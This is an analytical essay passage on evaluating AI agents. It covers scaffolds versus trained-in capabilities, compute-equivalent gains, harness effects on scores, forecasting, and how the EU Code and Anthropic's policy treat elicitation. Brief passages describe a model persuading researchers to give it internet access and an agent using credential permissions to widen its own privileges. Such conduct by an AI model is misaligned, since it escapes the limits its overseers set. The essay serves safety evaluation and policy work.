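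The vocabulary is less clear about scaffolds. Apollo Research says that scaffolding programs influence affordances, while scaffolding prompts shape capabilities. A plan-first workflow would then be an affordance if it was written in code but part of the system's capabilities if it was written in the prompt, even though the effect might be identical. And if "any hypothetical set of affordances" includes any program, then playing the whole game counts as an absolute capability of the tiny Qwen model, because of the ALFWorld program. The definition needs to limit how much of the solution an affordance may contain.

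Other frameworks draw the line differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts an agent's components and design as affordances, and executing code as a capability. The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists the ability to use tools among a model's capabilities and access to tools among its affordances. The European wording fits trained agents better, because executing code requires both the ability to write a working command and access to a machine that will run it, and training can put only the ability into the weights.

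However, a model can have some influence over its own access. Apollo Research describes a system that can reach the world only through a terminal used by researchers. If the system were capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the same concern about users who don't understand what access they are granting. How well a rule requiring human approval for each request works therefore depends on the approver's judgement.

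Access can also replace skill, as when agents downloaded the official fix in runs that Liu and Han then discarded for that reason. An evaluator therefore can't simply split the score of an agent with wide access into a part for skill and a part for access.

### What enhancements were worth in 2023

Before developers trained models in agent loops on a large scale, researchers tried to estimate how much a finished model gained from additions such as prompts, tools and scaffolds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called these post-training enhancements and expressed their value in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

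CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train a model, and C′ is the amount the model would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. If a model with a calculator scores as well as one without a calculator that was trained with five times the computing power, the gain is 5. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The table gives five of their estimates.

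| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, on facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT, a model trained to browse, on questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, on many benchmarks | over 9 | none | 10× |
| LATS, a tree-searching agent, on programming | over 10 | none | about 80× |
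| A verifier that picks from 100 solutions, on mathematics | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200× |

LATS makes up to 80 model calls because it goes up to eight levels deep, tries five options at each level, and calls the model twice for each option (8 × 5 × 2 = 80).

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, whose authors may have picked benchmarks that favoured their methods. The result also depends on how much ordinary training helps with the task. In one comparison, LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and the researchers assumed that it had taken ten times the computing power to train. If every 15 points cost a factor of ten, the gain is

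10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Had the two GPT models differed by 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

The unit doesn't work for agents. A model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead. Liu and Han later did this, but they measured the difference in scores rather than computing power.

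Several enhancements in the table are now trained into models such as o1 and o3. An outsider who adds "think step by step" to such a model should gain much less than the 2023 estimates suggest, because the developer's training already provides that gain. Each use still takes extra computation, since the model has to write out its reasoning. Anyone who can pay for tools and repeated attempts can also still use them.

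Davidson and colleagues concluded that safety evaluators should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better enhancement. A developer can allow for this with a safety buffer, which triggers protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

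A 10% success rate may sound like a cautious place to draw the line. But a user who can check the results and make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That part of the buffer is needed no matter how much of the scaffold a model has absorbed. The part that allowed for better planning prompts could perhaps shrink, but an evaluator who tests in only one harness should keep it in case the harness suits the model poorly.

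### Copied weights and withheld access

Absorbing scaffolding into the weights matters most to safety when a model leaves its developer's control. A developer who published a pipeline agent's weights, or had them stolen, could still keep the pipeline, so whoever had the weights had to design their own workflow. A trained agent needs only a short loop, and anyone who obtains its weights also obtains its tendency to plan, check results and try again.

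Harness overfitting is only weak protection against this. A thief may not have the harness that suits the model, but an outsider can often imitate tool names and formats, and anyone with the weights can train them further. Xu and colleagues needed only 293 tasks to make a small Qwen model far better in Codex. Adapting a frontier model would take more, but Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

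This also affects proposals to regulate AI through large training runs. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that such rules would miss enhancements cheap enough for many people to afford. Reinforcement learning on the scale that Moonshot used for Kimi K3 is expensive, so when training absorbs scaffolding, some of this work moves back to the few companies that regulators can watch. Once a company releases the weights, though, others can use the model without paying for that training. Apollo Research recommends that developers not release weights unless they can show that doing so is safe, and that someone track every copy of a highly capable model.

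A company that sells access to its model is in a similar position with scaffolds. If it withdraws its own coding agent, customers can still run the model in their own loop. It could once have withheld a planner by keeping the planning program private, but planning is now part of the model that answers every request. As long as the company doesn't release the weights, it can still monitor requests and refuse some of them, which Davidson and colleagues consider a partial substitute for safety buffers.

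Withholding access still works, but only for those who control the resource. A model provider can decide who uses its servers, but it doesn't control the customer's computer, where the customer's own program usually runs the tool calls. The owner of a repository can refuse write access, and a laboratory can refuse to connect its equipment. Some permissions also let an agent gain others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the example of an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so could allocate resources to itself or widen its own privileges. Such a permission deserves more caution than permission to edit a single file.

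### When a test understates ability

A poor fit between model and harness can hide a skill that someone else could use. Suppose a model needs five tool calls to repair a bug, and its repair is right 90% of the time once all the calls have gone through. An unfamiliar harness rejects a fifth of its calls, and one rejection ends the attempt. The model's score is

0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 29%

In a familiar harness that rejects only 1% of calls, the success rate would be 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 86%. Most harnesses allow retries, so the real gap would usually be smaller. But an evaluator who saw only the 29% result could easily conclude that the model was bad at repairing bugs.

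Testing in several harnesses, including the developer's own, makes this mistake less likely. But picking the best result for each task introduces the opposite error, because some of those results are lucky. METR once calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as whichever real agent had done best on it. The result was about 10 hours, nearly four times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR did this to check that its tasks could still measure longer horizons, and warned that the result was much too high for any real agent. An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another.

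Even with the best harness, an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to set upper bounds among the basic limits of evaluation. Apollo Research makes the same point about all behavioural tests, which can show that a system is able to do something but can't prove that it isn't. If training leaves less for scaffolds to add, a model's true ability may be closer to its measured ability, but the test can't show how close.

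Scaffolds may matter less when evaluators test for harmful behaviour instead of ability. Starace cites a study by Gringras with 62,808 observations of six frontier models in four deployment set-ups. It found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. Choosing not to do something harmful may depend less on tools than repairing a repository does. But the study used safety benchmarks, and an agent working for hours with real permissions has many more opportunities to misbehave.

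### Can a scaffold show what the next model will do alone?

If training keeps absorbing what scaffolds do, evaluators might be able to use an elaborate scaffold to preview what the next model can do. Scaffolds have previewed the kinds of behavior later models showed, since o1 and o3 did without being prompted what chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct had done two to three years earlier. But it is easy to pick successful examples in hindsight. LLM+P also gave models better plans, but developers didn't train models to imitate its planning program.

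A useful forecast would have to predict scores or dates. For model generation n, the error of a forecast based on scaffolds is

e = S(θ_{n+1}, simple) − S(θ_n, elaborate)

The scaffold helps only if this error is smaller than the error of simply extending the trend in bare-loop scores.

The closest data come from two studies that Starace summarises. Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the abilities of frontier agents with low and high elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Later models such as Opus 5.5 scored far above 62.2% in a bare loop, but this doesn't show whether the scaffolded score was a good forecast, because any rising trend would have passed it eventually. Ndzomga found that exact predictions get worse when scaffolds change, which is a reason to doubt the forecast, although the finding concerns transfer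 between scaffolds and not between generations of models.

As training absorbs what scaffolding used to add, scaffolded scores may also stop giving an early view of what later models can do unaided. On software repairs, Claude Code now adds almost nothing to a bare loop, so the scaffolded and unaided scores are nearly the same. An elaborate scaffold could still provide a preview on tasks where it adds a lot, such as the unfamiliar games in which Opus 4.8 did much better with its own notes and tools. A fair test would be whether a later model matches that score without them.

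METR forecasts from the trend in time horizons instead. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it calculated that OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 if growth were as fast as past data plausibly allowed. This assumes that there is no sudden breakthrough and that METR brought out the abilities of earlier and later models about equally well. According to Starace, METR's original paper on time horizons reports two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two of the models it tested and lighter work on the others, so part of the measured trend could reflect uneven effort.

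In its original paper, METR treats its measurements as reasonable lower bounds, because a better scaffold might raise them. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats the same measurements as rough upper bounds on what agents achieve in the real world, because agents do worse in messy surroundings than on benchmarks. The two views are compatible, since the first concerns better scaffolds on the same tasks and the second concerns different tasks.

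### What current rules ask of evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says evaluation should aim to uncover "the full range of what models can be used to achieve". It counts prompts and access to outside tools among the ways to improve a finished model. On this view, an evaluator should look for the most capable combination of model and scaffold, without first deciding which of them is responsible for the result.

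The European Code has the most specific requirements. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission notes. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for instance by adjusting scaffolding, tools and computing power or by fine-tuning the model. This elicitation must at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model, and it must also match the model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

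The requirement to match expected use addresses much of the problem the HAL team found, because a company that sells its model inside its own coding agent can't rely only on a test in a generic loop. The requirement to match possible attackers also covers fine-tuning if attackers could get the weights. The Code of Practice's glossary says that one model can have many versions, including versions with access to different tools, and that a company should assess the versions relevant to the risk. The Code therefore doesn't have to define where the model ends.

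Another provision is more exposed to harness effects. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and so avoid independent outside evaluation, if among other things it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in the HAL team's standard scaffold but above it in Claude Code. CORE-Bench doesn't test dangerous abilities, and the Code also requires that the company foresee no materially different risks and know of no relevant differences between the models. But a comparison in one harness could make a stronger model look weaker, so the benchmarks for this exemption should be run in the best harness known for each model.

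Under the Code, evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs that lower scores. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must also be able to give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of how their models fit into larger systems. The public summary can be much less specific, so the Code doesn't guarantee the public disclosure of scaffolds that the HAL team called for.

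The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July leaves more to the company's judgement. Anthropic promises to produce regular risk reports with the results of capability and alignment evaluations, and to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The main sections set no minimum standard for elicitation and don't specify a scaffold. A requirement for strong arguments has replaced the earlier numerical thresholds that Davidson and colleagues described.

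The policy's thresholds nevertheless fit the redrawn line well. One applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" together with a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Neither the weights nor the permissions alone would meet this threshold. For automated research, one test is whether the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This test applies to complete agents, regardless of how much of their capability comes from the weights. The policy's recommendations for the industry also cover stolen and modified weights, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

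The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers reported about models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reported measures include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in weapons-related tests. These measures give a model more computing power or more attempts, but they don't show whether the harness suited the model.

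METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an outside evaluator handles this. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. In addition to its own scaffold, METR tried Codex and a scaffold with automatic compaction. At METR's request, OpenAI confirmed that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR could not check this independently, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

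When training absorbs scaffolding into a model, evaluators depend more on such assurances, because a closed developer need not disclose which harnesses the model was trained in. A list of those harnesses, with their tool formats and context limits, would show outside evaluators where the model is likely to perform best. The developer could provide this list without releasing any weights.
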